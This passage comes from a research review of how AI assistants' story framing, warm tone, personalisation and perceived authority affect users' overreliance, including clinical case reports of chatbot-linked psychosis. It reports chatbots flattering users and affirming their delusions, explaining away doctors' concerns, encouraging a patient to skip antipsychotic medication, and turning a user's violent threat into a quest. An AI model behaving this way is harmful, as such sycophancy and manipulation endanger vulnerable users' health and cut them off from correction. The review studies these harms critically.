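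|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading an expert's story | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Writing about something unrelated | 0.80 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.90 | 0.67 |

Closeness here means that people could imagine how the danger would affect them and felt it was relevant to their lives. The study did not measure how likely they thought the danger was. Someone may vividly picture a satellite attack and still consider it improbable, so the results do not show that people came to overestimate the risk.

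Absorption in the story (narrative transportation) explained little of the change in attitudes. The study's estimates imply that the personalised story raised absorption by only about 0.24 standard deviations compared with the expert's story, assuming all the measures use the same standardised scale. All of that increase was associated with closeness, which also predicted attitudes better than absorption did. The researchers measured all of these at the same time, so they could not establish which caused which. But the pattern suggests that a story about the user may persuade mainly because it seems to concern them, even if it is not especially gripping.

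The participants kept objecting to suggestions, and accepted only 4,068 of 23,496, or about 17%. Some thought a 14-month wait was implausible, and one found the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". A few details were plainly false, such as a phone call to an aunt who had died. During early testing, users complained when the system completed "I was..." with an emotion they did not feel, so the researchers instructed it to leave thoughts and feelings to the writer.

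People evidently check a story's claims against their own lives when they can, but they have much less to compare them with when the claims are about what their talents are worth or what their future holds. The system helped with the writing but, unlike a guide, gave no advice about what to do next. The experiments also changed the personal details, the opening and the method of writing together, so they do not show how much of the effect came from making the participant the main character.

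### From a special mission to a closed story

Psychiatrists have described conversations in which a story about the user became a delusion, a fixed belief that contrary evidence does not change. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You're Not Crazy*, credit the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard with foreseeing this in 2023, when he asked whether chatbots would produce delusions in people prone to psychosis. Østergaard later proposed that a chatbot could also help trigger or prolong mania by echoing the user's elation. Journalists published many of the first accounts, including a New York Times article by Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman in August 2025 on how chatbots "go into a delusional spiral".

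According to the review *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, reported cases often begin with practical use and move on to personal questions, at which point the chatbot's sycophancy starts to reinforce the user's beliefs. Published chats show in more detail how the story develops.

The user usually brings the premise. Pierre and colleagues describe Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional whose brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier. She wondered whether he had made an AI copy of himself and whether she was "supposed to find" it. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who already believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a "mission" when he began spending most of his evenings with a chatbot.

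The chatbot then confirms at least part of the premise. OpenAI's GPT-4o warned Ms. A that it could not replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it listed traces he had left online and told her that tools for "digital resurrection" were emerging. As her conviction grew, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) quotes similar replies to a man in his thirties who had taken psychedelic mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a party. When he told ChatGPT about a spiritual awakening, it replied that he was "joining a lineage of artists, prophets, weirdos, and genius misfits". When he asked whether he had created a parallel universe, it agreed only in the sense that his perception had changed so much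 that "reality feels upgraded". A man in a manic state may miss that this is a metaphor and hear only the agreement.

After that, the user and the chatbot elaborate the story together. Ms. A gave the chatbot more details about her brother, pressed it to "unlock" information and told it to use "magical realism energy". In Shah and Morrin's report, the chatbot suggested ways for the man to brand and promote his revelations. It also included itself in the story by calling his experience "a co-authored spiritual awakening experience with an AI". By the time Ms. A reached hospital, she believed that ChatGPT was testing her, which is what the donor does to the hero in the fairy tales Propp studied. After her first hospital stay, she named the chatbot Alfred, after Batman's butler.

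*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a larger collection of chats, from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The chatbots often rephrased and extended something the user had said, then told the user that they were unique and that their ideas had grand implications. Software classified 37.5% of the chatbots' messages as making such claims of grand significance. Nine of the 19 chats involved a new pseudoscientific theory, such as travel faster than light, and one user tried to found a church and wrote at length as a prophet who would unite the religions.

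Finally, the assistant can make people who doubt the story part of it. When the man in Shah and Morrin's report asked why he was in hospital, ChatGPT answered that the intensity of his experience "can easily be interpreted by others as a mental health crisis" and that he was in "a space that's too vast for most people to hold". This answer turned the doctors' judgement, which could have warned him that something was wrong, into a sign of how little they understood. Moore and colleagues also found chatbots dismissing or explaining away evidence against a user's preferred story. In an extreme case, a user threatened to kill people at an AI company because he believed that it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot made the threat a later stage of a quest by suggesting that he first try to bring her back and then, if he still wanted to, take revenge with her beside him.

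*YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026), an analysis by the narrative scholar Hanna-Riikka Roine and co-authors, calls this way of keeping users engaged "affirmative narration". The chatbot first encourages the user to see it as an intelligent and reliable character. It then draws on masterplots, the story templates that a culture reuses, and the characters and plot affirm the user and isolate them from other people. This explains why the doubters matter so much, since a hero who is alone with the guide has nobody else to ask. But the analysis uses only conversations that had disturbed or harmed someone, so it cannot show how often the same devices appear in harmless ones.

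Some patients followed the advice. The 19-year-old called his chatbot Noah and said it was "the only person that understands me". When he worried about his antipsychotic medicine, Noah repeatedly agreed that all chemicals are poisons and encouraged him to skip doses. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas think this probably contributed to his poor response to treatment, though they note that he also had little insight into his illness. The man in Shah and Morrin's report declined the antipsychotic olanzapine in the emergency department and said the chatbot's advice had influenced him. He accepted the drug after doctors admitted him to a ward. Both cases are overreliance in the strict sense, because the patients acted on bad advice.

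The chatbots did not always encourage the man's adventure story. ChatGPT told him to get enough sleep, not to leave his job without a plan and not to release an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. A sensible guide in an adventure story might give the same warnings, and they did not change his belief that he was on an adventure.

### What the cases can show about cause

A case report can show that something happened at least once, and a complete chat log can show the order of events, but neither can show what would have happened without the chatbot. In most of these cases, something else could have caused the psychosis. The table includes the case of a 13-year-old girl described in *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026).

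| Report | What the chatbot contributed | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Pierre and colleagues | Encouraged the hope of contact with a dead brother | Prescribed stimulants, lost sleep, a mood disorder, a tendency to magical thinking |
| Shah and Morrin | Affirmed a spiritual awakening and discouraged medicine | Heavy drug use, about five hours' sleep in six nights, debt and bereavement |
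| Palaniyappan and Krishnadas | Agreed that medicines are poisons | Psychosis that had already begun |
| Aquilina | Suggested that the girl had supernatural powers | A feverish illness, a week of total insomnia |

Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause of their patient's illness and call the chatbot's contribution speculative. Amandeep Jutla, an outside neuropsychiatrist, told Live Science for its article *Diagnostic dilemma* that the chatbot was unlikely to be the only cause of Ms. A's psychosis.

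Ms. A's relapse is better evidence for the role of her other risk factors than for that of the chatbot. Her delusions disappeared in hospital and came back three months later, after she had returned to long conversations with ChatGPT. Doctors sometimes conclude that a drug caused a reaction from a similar pattern, in which the reaction stops when they withdraw the drug and returns when the patient takes it again. But by the time Ms. A relapsed, her outpatient psychiatrist had also stopped her antipsychotic and restarted her stimulant, and she had lost sleep while travelling. She had also moved to a newer model, GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and Pierre and colleagues write that the second set of delusions arose largely without its encouragement.

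Vulnerability and the chatbot can still both be causes, just as peanuts cause a reaction even though they make only some people ill. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose such an interaction, in which a user's vulnerabilities and habits combine with a chatbot's sycophancy and its tendency to invent facts. Pierre and colleagues likewise conclude from Ms. A's chats that the chatbot helped form her first delusions and was not merely their subject. The chats support this conclusion, because some of the content of her beliefs came from the chatbot's replies, but they do not show that she would have stayed well with a less agreeable chatbot or with none.

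Sycophancy is harder to rule out, because it could explain these cases without any story. Noah didn't need a plot to agree that chemicals are poisons. An assistant that endorses whatever it hears will endorse a user's mission as readily as a bad tax return. On this view, the hero and the guide are just the form that agreement takes when the user has grand ideas. The story seems to add something mainly when the chatbot explains away other people's doubts, since simply agreeing with the user doesn't explain why doctors disagree. Even so, a sycophantic assistant might offer such an explanation whenever a user complains about a doctor.

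The man in Shah and Morrin's report later gave the same prompt to a different language model, which suggested that he see a doctor. This suggests the model's design was a factor, but it was a single prompt, and he wrote it after recovering. The replies he originally received came from GPT-4o, the model in 81% of the chats that Moore and colleagues analysed. But GPT-4o was so popular that it would appear in many harmful conversations even if it were no worse than other models.

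Medical records give some idea of how often doctors notice such cases. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* reports on the records of 215,712 patients receiving mental health care. The researchers classified 28 of them (0.013%) as having AI psychosis and put another 28, whose psychotic symptoms involved AI, in a separate group. Delusions have long drawn on the technology of their time, so some patients would probably have beliefs about chatbots even if chatbots had no effect on anyone's health. The count of AI psychosis cases is probably too low, because doctors do not always ask about chatbots or record the answer. It also cannot be used to calculate the risk per user, because the records do not show how many of the other patients had long conversations with a chatbot and came to no harm.

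These cases show how a person can come to treat objections to a story as support for it. This could happen in a milder form to someone with an overoptimistic business plan and no illness. But the cases are a poor basis for predicting how a mentor persona will affect most users.

### The missing experiment

A short search of preprints found no experiment that randomly assigns people a storyline with the user as hero and the assistant as guide and measures how much wrong advice they accept, though a wider search might find one. The closest experiments each include part of this design.

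Rogers and colleagues randomly assigned the hero's role, but their participants had no adviser. *The As-If Machine* randomly assigned a personal story written with an AI, but the AI gave no advice that could be right or wrong. Research on wrong advice leaves out the story. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people given AI advice are less willing to suspend judgement, even when the advice is wrong. When money depended on the answer, participants suspended judgement more often, gave more correct answers and asked for the advice less, but the advice still made them less willing to suspend judgement. Casting the user as a hero on a quest might strengthen that effect, because a hero who admits to not knowing has to interrupt the quest to find out.

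*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) includes questions that would suit a direct test of the guide framing. Participants say how likely they would be to follow the adviser in a real situation and, separately, how often it said something incorrect. Their answers could distinguish users who miss the errors from those who notice them and still follow the adviser. The second group may have decided that a mistake or two is a normal part of the hero's story.

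An experiment to separate the effect of the story from that of sycophancy would need four groups, varying both whether the user is cast as the hero and whether the assistant agrees readily. All four would get advice on something ordinary, such as changing careers, with the same errors planted in it. Halfway through, an outside adviser would correctly point out one of the errors and object just as confidently to a piece of good advice. If the story leads users to see criticism as a trial the hero must overcome, those cast as the hero should dismiss the correct objection more often than other users do. Their response to the mistaken objection would show whether they had become worse at judging criticism or just harder to persuade.

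Such an effect might be small. Rogers and colleagues found an effect of 0.22 standard deviations on meaning in life. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, an experiment comparing two groups would need about 325 people in each. It would also have to exclude people at risk of psychosis, so the results would apply to ordinary overreliance and could not establish what happened to Ms. A.

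## Warm tone, familiarity and the feeling of a relationship

The 19-year-old whose chatbot encouraged him to skip his medicine called it the only person who understood him. He may have listened to it partly because he felt close to it, and people can feel close to a chatbot even if it never tells them a story. Companies encourage closeness when they give an assistant a friendly tone, a name and a memory for personal details, all of which suit a guide who stays with the user for months. A friendly tone is much easier to study than a bond because experimenters can quickly change an assistant's tone, but they can't instruct people to form a bond, which takes time.

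### Feeling noticed and feeling attached

Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced the term "parasocial interaction" in 1956. They wanted to explain the one-sided but emotional ties that audiences form with people on radio and television, according to *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025). Researchers now often use the term only for a feeling during contact, such as a viewer's sense that a newsreader is speaking to them personally. A parasocial relationship continues between contacts, as when a viewer misses the newsreader over the summer or buys the coffee she recommends.

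Questionnaires do not always separate what people feel during contact with an AI from their sense of a relationship with it. One scale that Hwang and colleagues used measures a feeling during contact, namely whether people felt that the AI "knew I was there". An older scale, the Parasocial Interaction scale, measures whether the companion makes people feel comfortable, as if they were with a friend. Despite its name, that scale is closer to measuring a relationship.

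A chatbot's reply depends on what the user has just written, so the user has some basis for feeling noticed, unlike someone watching a newsreader who doesn't know they exist. The relationship is still one-sided, because the chatbot loses nothing if its advice turns out badly. Its advice is also more private. Viewers who follow a television cook's recipe can compare results with their neighbours, but usually nobody else sees what a chatbot tells one person about their marriage.

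### A friendly assistant argues with the experts

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, tested whether a friendly tone makes an assistant more convincing. They told 407 people in the United Kingdom about Harborview, an imaginary city planning automatic flood barriers. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants approved or rejected this budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100. After talking to an assistant that argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, they decided and rated again.

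The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and used the same prepared arguments with everyone. The warm version praised the participant's questions and added emojis. The tailored version said it would explain things in terms of the participant's job, studies or hobbies, then used analogies from that field. The researchers randomly assigned about 100 people to each of the four combinations, with or without warmth and with or without tailoring.

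The plain version, neither warm nor tailored, persuaded people most. The researchers measured persuasion as the number of points by which confidence in the experts fell. They estimated the difference from the plain version as follows, where "warm" and "tailored" are each 1 if the assistant had that feature and 0 if it did not:

difference in persuasion = −7.2 × warm − 7.1 × tailored + 11.3 × warm × tailored

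Warmth alone made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive, and so did tailoring alone. An assistant with both features was only about 3 points less persuasive than one with neither, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Yazan and colleagues offer several explanations that they did not test. Praise and personal remarks may look like attempts to persuade. The analogies may have diluted the arguments, because they added about 21 words to each answer but no information about flooding. Personal references may seem natural from a friendly assistant but odd from a neutral one, which would explain why the combination did better than either feature alone.

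The size of these effects is uncertain. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a standardised effect of 0.20 for warmth or tailoring, and both estimates were about 0.15. Effects that only just reach significance in too small a sample tend to shrink in replications. When the researchers adjusted for the length and readability of the answers, the separate effects of warmth and tailoring were no longer significant, but the interaction between them was significant. It is safer to conclude that friendliness gave the assistant no advantage.

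The differences in persuasion did not carry over to decisions. Between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, with no detectable difference between the four versions. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it later approved it. A plain chatbot was evidently enough to turn many people against an expert recommendation. But every participant heard the counterarguments from an AI, so the experiment cannot show whether the same arguments would have been as effective coming from a person or a leaflet. It also does not measure overreliance, because the budget question had no right answer.

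Participants also rated two kinds of trust. Emotional trust is feeling secure about relying on the assistant, and competent trust is believing that it knows its subject. Neither warmth nor tailoring detectably changed either kind. Among people with similar emotional trust, those with more competent trust lost more confidence in the experts and were more likely to reject the budget. Among people with similar competent trust, those with more emotional trust were persuaded less. Colombatto and colleagues similarly found that people who thought ChatGPT was intelligent took more of its advice, while people who thought it had feelings took somewhat less. However, participants in the flood experiment rated their trust after deciding, so the decision may have influenced their trust.

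### A friendly assistant gives wrong answers

The same team also ran an experiment using questions with right answers. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, each with four options. One question was which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The right answer is the Champawat tigress, but the chatbot's answer was the Anopheles mosquito, which is a group of animals. Each person saw the chatbot's answer to each question from the start, and three of the six answers were wrong.

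About half of the participants used a neutral chatbot, and the rest used a warm one. To keep the content the same, the researchers had the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral chatbot's answers. The warm versions began with "Amazing question!", used emotional words and emojis, and ended by offering to explore the topic further. Participants could ask the chatbot questions, press a web search button or visit any other site, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

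People differed greatly in how much they checked. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 for none. Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people questioned the chatbot, consulted another AI or opened a web page.

Trust in chatbots was a much better predictor of checking. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check web pages or other AI tools and more likely to ask the same chatbot more questions. Pyae found almost no link between trust and checking, but relied on people's own reports of their checking, whereas the browser extension recorded it. However, participants rated their trust at the end, and some may have lowered it because they had found the chatbot's mistakes while checking.

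The warm version of the chatbot about doubled the odds that people chose its wrong answer, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1 to 3.9 times, based on the standard error. If the odds doubled, someone who would otherwise choose the wrong answer half the time would choose it about two-thirds of the time. The result is statistically significant (p = 0.030), but the true effect could be very small.

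People also seem to have agreed more with the warm chatbot's right answers, with odds about 1.9 times as high as for the neutral version, though the difference just missed significance (p = 0.057). This increase is so similar to the one for wrong answers that the experiment gives little reason to think warmth weakens people's resistance to errors in particular. Warmth may make people slightly more inclined to agree with whatever the chatbot says, but even that is uncertain, because the effect on agreement across all answers was not significant (p = 0.077).

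Warmth had no significant effect on accuracy, either overall or on the questions the chatbot got wrong. With four options, someone who rejects a wrong answer can still choose another wrong one. If warmth led 10 more people to accept the chatbot's mistake, and 6 of them would otherwise have picked a different wrong option, the group would lose only 4 right answers. It may gain about as many on questions where the chatbot is right, since half of the chatbot's answers in this experiment were right.

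### How both results can hold

Warmth reduced persuasion in one experiment and increased agreement with errors in the other. The experiments differed in more than the result.

| | *Personalized to Persuade* | *The Decision to Verify* |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Whether to approve a flood budget | Obscure facts |
| Right answer | None | One of four options |
| Before the chatbot spoke | People read the experts' advice and made a decision | People had only the question |
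| Outcome | Confidence in the experts, change of decision | Choosing the chatbot's answer |
| Warm tone | Praise and emojis throughout a conversation | Praise, emotional words, emojis and an offer to continue |

In the flood experiment, the assistant contradicted a panel of experts, and people may question the motives of a cheerful assistant that does this. The quiz had no rival adviser, and someone who doesn't know which country has the second-highest plant biodiversity in South America may settle for the option that comes with a friendly explanation. To follow the assistant, participants in the flood experiment also had to reverse a decision they had already made, while those in the quiz saw its answer before forming their own.

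The two experiments also measured different outcomes. Confidence in the experts is an attitude towards people other than the assistant, so a fall in persuasion need not mean that people would accept fewer of the assistant's own claims. Decisions are easier to compare with quiz answers, and the two experiments hardly conflict on them. Warmth had close to zero effect on rejecting the budget, but the confidence interval allows for a modest change in either direction. The increase in the quiz experiment could also be modest. An experimenter could test the explanation about opponents by adding a dissenting expert to half of the quiz questions. If the explanation is right, the warm chatbot should lose its advantage on those questions.

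Both experiments kept the advice as constant as possible, but a company that makes its assistant friendlier may also change the advice it gives. Yazan and colleagues cite research by Ibrahim and others, which found that training language models to sound warm could make them less accurate and more sycophantic. They also cite work by Takayanagi and others, whose participants trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was worse. Users of a warm assistant could therefore make more mistakes because the assistant is wrong more often, even if they accept the same proportion of its wrong advice.

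### Advice fitted to the person

A guide who knows the user can sound friendly and also explain why a recommendation suits that person's circumstances. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, separated these two kinds of personalisation in an experiment with 240 American investors. Style-based personalisation matched the AI's way of talking to the participant's personality, while context-based personalisation framed its arguments to fit the participant's values and background.

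Participants ranked three real pharmaceutical companies, with their names hidden, as long-term investments, then discussed the ranking with an AI and ranked the companies again. The AI argued for one of the six possible rankings, which the researchers had assigned in advance regardless of the participant's own choice. Its evidence and recommendation were the same whichever kind of personalisation it used.

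With context-based personalisation, 59.2% of people changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without it. They also moved further towards the AI's order, by an average of 1.48 points instead of 0.98 on a 0-to-4 distance scale. Style-based personalisation raised the share who changed their ranking from 40.8% to 53.3%, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

Neither kind of argument detectably changed how participants rated the AI's correctness, intelligence, likeability or trustworthiness, although those who received context-based arguments said that it had influenced them more. Participants who had started further from the AI's ranking moved more towards it but judged its advice less correct. A company that tracked only trust and satisfaction would have seen almost no sign of the AI's influence.

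In the flood experiment, tailoring made the assistant less persuasive. The difference may lie in how each assistant used what it knew about the person. The flood assistant might have compared flood barriers to a hospital ward when talking to a nurse, which gives her no new reason to reject a budget. The investment assistant might tell an investor close to retirement that a company's steady earnings suit someone who will soon need the money. Age and values are relevant to choosing an investment, and a good human adviser would consider them.

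The investors' change of mind was less reasonable than it might seem, because the AI's ranking had nothing to do with what suited them and was, on average, no better for them than any of the other five. The AI could evidently make an arbitrary recommendation sound as though it fitted the person. The experiment can't show how many investors made mistakes, since any of the rankings could be a reasonable preference. Context-based arguments also did not make people any more willing to invest in the company the AI ranked first than general arguments did. Still, this is the clearest experimental evidence in this area that an AI's familiarity with a user's circumstances can change a decision, even without making the AI more likeable.

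### Five days and four weeks

Single conversations leave little time for a bond to form. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had people talk to a language model about their personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The analysis covers 992 people, each randomly assigned to a model that knew nothing about them, one that received summaries of their earlier conversations, or one that received a profile based on a long questionnaire.

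People's sense of closeness to the AI rose by 0.15 points per session, or about 0.6 points from the first day to the last. Their ratings of its competence and usefulness rose at nearly the same rate, and their reported willingness to take its advice rose by 0.08 points per session. These increases appeared in all three groups, including the one whose model kept no memory from one day to the next. Talking to the AI repeatedly seems to have mattered more than whether it had a memory of earlier sessions.

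All the groups used an AI, so the study has no comparison with people who spent the week talking to a friend or to nobody. The increases could also have come partly from other things that changed from day to day, such as the topic or people's habits in answering the questionnaire. About 10% of those who completed the first session did not finish the study, and people who disliked the AI may have been more likely to drop out. Closeness and willingness to take advice rose over the same days, but that does not show that one caused the other.

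Personalisation initially made people less receptive. After the first session, willingness to take advice was 0.34 points lower with a model that had a memory, and 0.39 points lower with one that had a user profile, than with a model that had no instructions to personalise. The memory was still empty at that point, so the researchers suspect that the general instructions to personalise caused the drop. They suggest that an AI that acts as if it knows someone can seem presumptuous before the two are acquainted. The gap later narrowed in the profile group.

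After the last conversation, participants judged an AI's suggestions for unusual uses of a household object, some of which were impossible. The three groups accepted about the same number of impossible suggestions, so personalisation had no detectable effect on overreliance in this task. In an unplanned analysis, the memory group accepted more of the plausible suggestions.

The week may also have affected how people felt about asking other people for help. At the end, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. Comfort with asking people had fallen in the memory group and the group without personalisation, but not in the profile group. If participants went on to ask people less often, they would have fewer chances to hear that the chatbot was wrong. The study recorded how comfortable they felt, but not whom they later asked.

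Hwang and colleagues surveyed 303 adults who already had AI companions on Replika or Character.AI, apps on which people talk to artificial characters. They then invited some respondents to talk once a week, for four weeks, to a new chatbot called Study Bot. It ran on GPT-4.1, had brief instructions to act as a companion and listen, and could draw on earlier sessions. The four-week study was small, with 110 people in the first week and 84 in the last.

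The table shows how much higher participants rated their own companion than Study Bot, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling that the AI is aware of them | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Feeling comfortable, as with a friend | 0.56 | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Seeing the AI as irreplaceable | 0.92 | 1.17 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

From the first conversation, people felt about as noticed by Study Bot, which was new to them and had little personality, as by their own companion, which they had often known for more than a month. The bond developed more slowly. After four weeks, Study Bot still scored well below their own companion on comfort and irreplaceability. This fits the distinction between parasocial interaction and a parasocial relationship, and it suggests that an assistant can make people feel noticed without an elaborate persona.

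Hwang and colleagues emphasise that by the third week Study Bot was becoming more like the person's own companion on most measures. With so few participants, the two may still have differed even where the gap was no longer statistically significant, and those who stayed for all four weeks probably liked the bot more than those who left. The questionnaires covered attachment, disclosure and dependence but did not measure whether people trusted the bot's advice or followed it. The study is therefore evidence about how closeness develops, but it is evidence about overreliance only if closeness leads to overreliance.

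### Trust inside companion chats

Advice and affection mix in real conversations. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, analysed 114 conversations that 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI donated. The donors appear to come from Hwang and colleagues' survey, so the two studies are not independent. Three to five people read each conversation and marked messages that suggested emotional overreliance, which the researchers take to include intense, exclusive or compulsive attachment as well as giving up one's own judgement.

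At least one marked message appeared in 72 of the conversations (63%). Two of the categories are directly relevant to advice. "Parasocial trust", in which users treat the AI's personal advice or assessments as credible, appeared in 22 conversations. "Emotional deference", in which users let the AI decide matters such as whether their own reaction was justified, appeared in 13. Heavy users accounted for much of the total, with five conversations containing 61% of all marked messages.

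The researchers also looked for harm arising from the relationship with the AI and found it in 12 conversations. Parasocial trust occurred with harm 21 times, and in 11 of these the harm was dependency. Part of this overlap probably comes from the definitions, since parasocial trust and dependency describe similar behaviour. One man kept asking a character called Psychologist whether he should contact a girl he liked, and the researchers cite his requests for more guidance as examples of both.

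Trust in a companion was not always harmful. One woman in the study followed a chatbot's suggestion to talk to other people about her problems and said it helped. Closeness also didn't stop users from objecting. Another woman told her chatbot that it was blaming her for what had happened and that she didn't need it to rescue her, but she also asked it for advice about her boyfriend and gave its answers considerable weight. Nobody judged whether the advice was right, so the counts of how often people trusted a companion don't measure how often that trust was misplaced.

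Teenagers describe similar attachments. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) examines 318 posts on a forum about Character.AI by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. Attachment to a bot was a theme in 43 of the posts. Some teenagers had given bots the full role of a guide by creating them as substitute parents, and one asked whether it was healthy to rely on them for "missing parental guidance".

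This study uses "overreliance" to mean excessive use, with consequences such as lost sleep and falling grades. It does not examine whether the teenagers followed bad advice. The researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "addict", "rely" and "quit", so the sample is largely people worried about their own use. The sample can illustrate what such a bond is like, but not how common it is.

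People may also trust an assistant before they have formed any bond with it. In *Metaphors as Scaffolds*, Kim and Hiniker (2026) revisited design interviews with 23 people aged 15 to 24, who had imagined a social network for the wizarding school in *Harry Potter*. The interviewer asked them to picture Dobby, a loyal house-elf, as a personal assistant, and they often began treating him as a confidant within minutes. One decided that he was more of a roommate than a maid, and another would have told him about problems they could not discuss with anyone in the real world.

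One participant gave Dobby access to everything because house-elves are so loyal. The interviewer then mentioned a House Elf Association, representing an institution that collects data, and the participant withdrew access to private material from when they were younger. The participant seemed to have been treating Dobby as a friend until the interviewer mentioned an organisation behind him.

This small study of an imaginary assistant had no comparison group, and its participants already had years of affection for a character from a novel. Users of an app called Mentor would have no such history with it. The interviews were also about secrets, and a person may tell a friend everything without having a high opinion of the friend's judgement. Similarly, the companion video that Chen and colleagues tested, which compared language models to a caring friend, did not raise people's trust in the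 models' results.

### Who seeks closeness in the first place

Lonely or trusting people may be more likely both to seek a close relationship with an AI and to follow its advice. Closeness and reliance would then be correlated even if neither affected the other. Suppose 100 lonely users follow 60% of an assistant's wrong advice and 100 other users follow 40%, whatever its persona. If 80 of the lonely users and 20 of the others choose a companion persona, companion users will follow 56% of the wrong advice on average, and the remaining users 44%. This 12-point difference comes entirely from which users chose the persona.

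There is good evidence that people differ before they start talking to an AI. Among the teenagers' posts, 39 described turning to Character.AI to cope with distress and 24 mentioned loneliness or isolation. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, people's ratings of their own companion predicted their ratings of Study Bot on every measure, so they brought much of the relationship with them. Surveys and donated conversations cannot separate what people bring from the effect of the AI, however many researchers collect.

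The experiments on warmth, tailoring and investment advice assigned people to versions at random. Lonely people were about equally likely to receive each version, so a difference between versions cannot come from who chose which one. But those experiments tested brief changes of tone and content and did not create a relationship. Akbulut and colleagues followed the same people over time, which accounts for loneliness and other stable traits because each person is compared with themselves. It does not rule out other things that changed during the week.

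A trial by Kirk and colleagues, summarised by Akbulut and colleagues, came closer to creating a bond. Instead of letting people choose how friendly their AI was, as they normally would, the researchers assigned them to chatbots that sought a relationship with more or less intensity. People used the chatbots for several weeks or less, depending on the outcome being measured. The intensity had some effects on attachment. Giving the chatbot access to earlier conversations also made people more likely to see it as a friend than as a tool. Closeness can therefore come partly from a chatbot's design, and not only from the kind of people who seek it. The summary does not mention any effect on how much wrong advice people accepted.

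Random assignment can also reveal whether closeness leads to overreliance, but only if the assigned assistants differ in how close people feel to them. If they affect reliance only through closeness, a researcher can estimate the effect of one extra point of closeness as

effect of closeness = difference in wrong advice followed / difference in closeness

In the DeepMind study, average closeness in the two personalised groups was only 0.03 and 0.06 points higher than in the group without personalisation. All three groups accepted similar numbers of impossible suggestions, but because they were almost equally close to their AI, this result is almost no evidence about the effect of closeness. Dividing the differences in acceptance by such small differences in closeness would make any chance variation look like a huge effect.

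A better test would have people use either an assistant that seeks a relationship or one that stays businesslike for several weeks, and then plant errors in the advice. It should measure loneliness at the start, because lonely people may both seek out a companion and be more affected by it. In that case, an average over ordinary volunteers would understate the risk to lonely people. If the two groups are equally large and the difference between the effects on lonely people and on others is as large as the average effect, detecting that difference takes about four times as many participants as only comparing the two assistants.

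## Treating the assistant as an authority in real conversations

People can feel close to someone without accepting their judgement. A woman may love her brother and ignore his financial advice, or dislike a surgeon and still have the operation he recommends. Similarly, a user can let an assistant make a decision for them whether or not they are fond of the assistant.

Deference is often reasonable. A patient with pneumonia is right to take the antibiotic a competent doctor prescribes, because the doctor knows far more about antibiotics, answers to a professional body for mistakes, and can change the drug if it doesn't work. A patient with advanced cancer can also rely on the doctor's estimate of how many months chemotherapy would add. But whether those months are worth the nausea depends on what the patient cares about, which the doctor can't learn from medical training, so a good doctor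 gives the estimate and leaves the decision to the patient.

Whether to leave a husband is a question of both facts and values, and a chatbot has only one spouse's account of the facts. Since such questions have no agreed right answer, researchers have looked instead at how users address the assistant, what they ask it to decide, whether they report following its advice, and what they do when money depends on the decision.

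### A week of conversations with Claude

In the largest study, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with the assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers are at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

The study calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values or what they did next. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary of the study that the team could not directly confirm harm from transcripts, so the team measured the potential for harm. A visit to the doctor also has this potential, because the doctor controls the prescription and much of what patients understand about their own health. The visit may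 or may not lead to harm, depending on whether the doctor acts in the patient's interest.

The study distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment potential. Reality distortion potential arises when the assistant could lead a user to false beliefs, for instance by agreeing that a neighbour is spying through the television. Value judgment distortion potential arises when the user lets the assistant decide what is right or what someone deserves. Action distortion potential arises when the user hands over decisions or actions that express their values, such as what to write to a former partner, but not when they hand over ordinary coding.

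Sharma and colleagues treated authority projection as an "amplifying factor" that might make harm more likely without being harmful itself. They rated it on four levels. The other amplifying factors were attachment, dependency and vulnerability.

| Level | How the user treats the assistant | Example of what a user might write |
|---|---|---|
| None | As a tool or an equal | "I've decided to go with option B instead" |
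| Mild | As an authority on some subjects | "You're the expert on this" |
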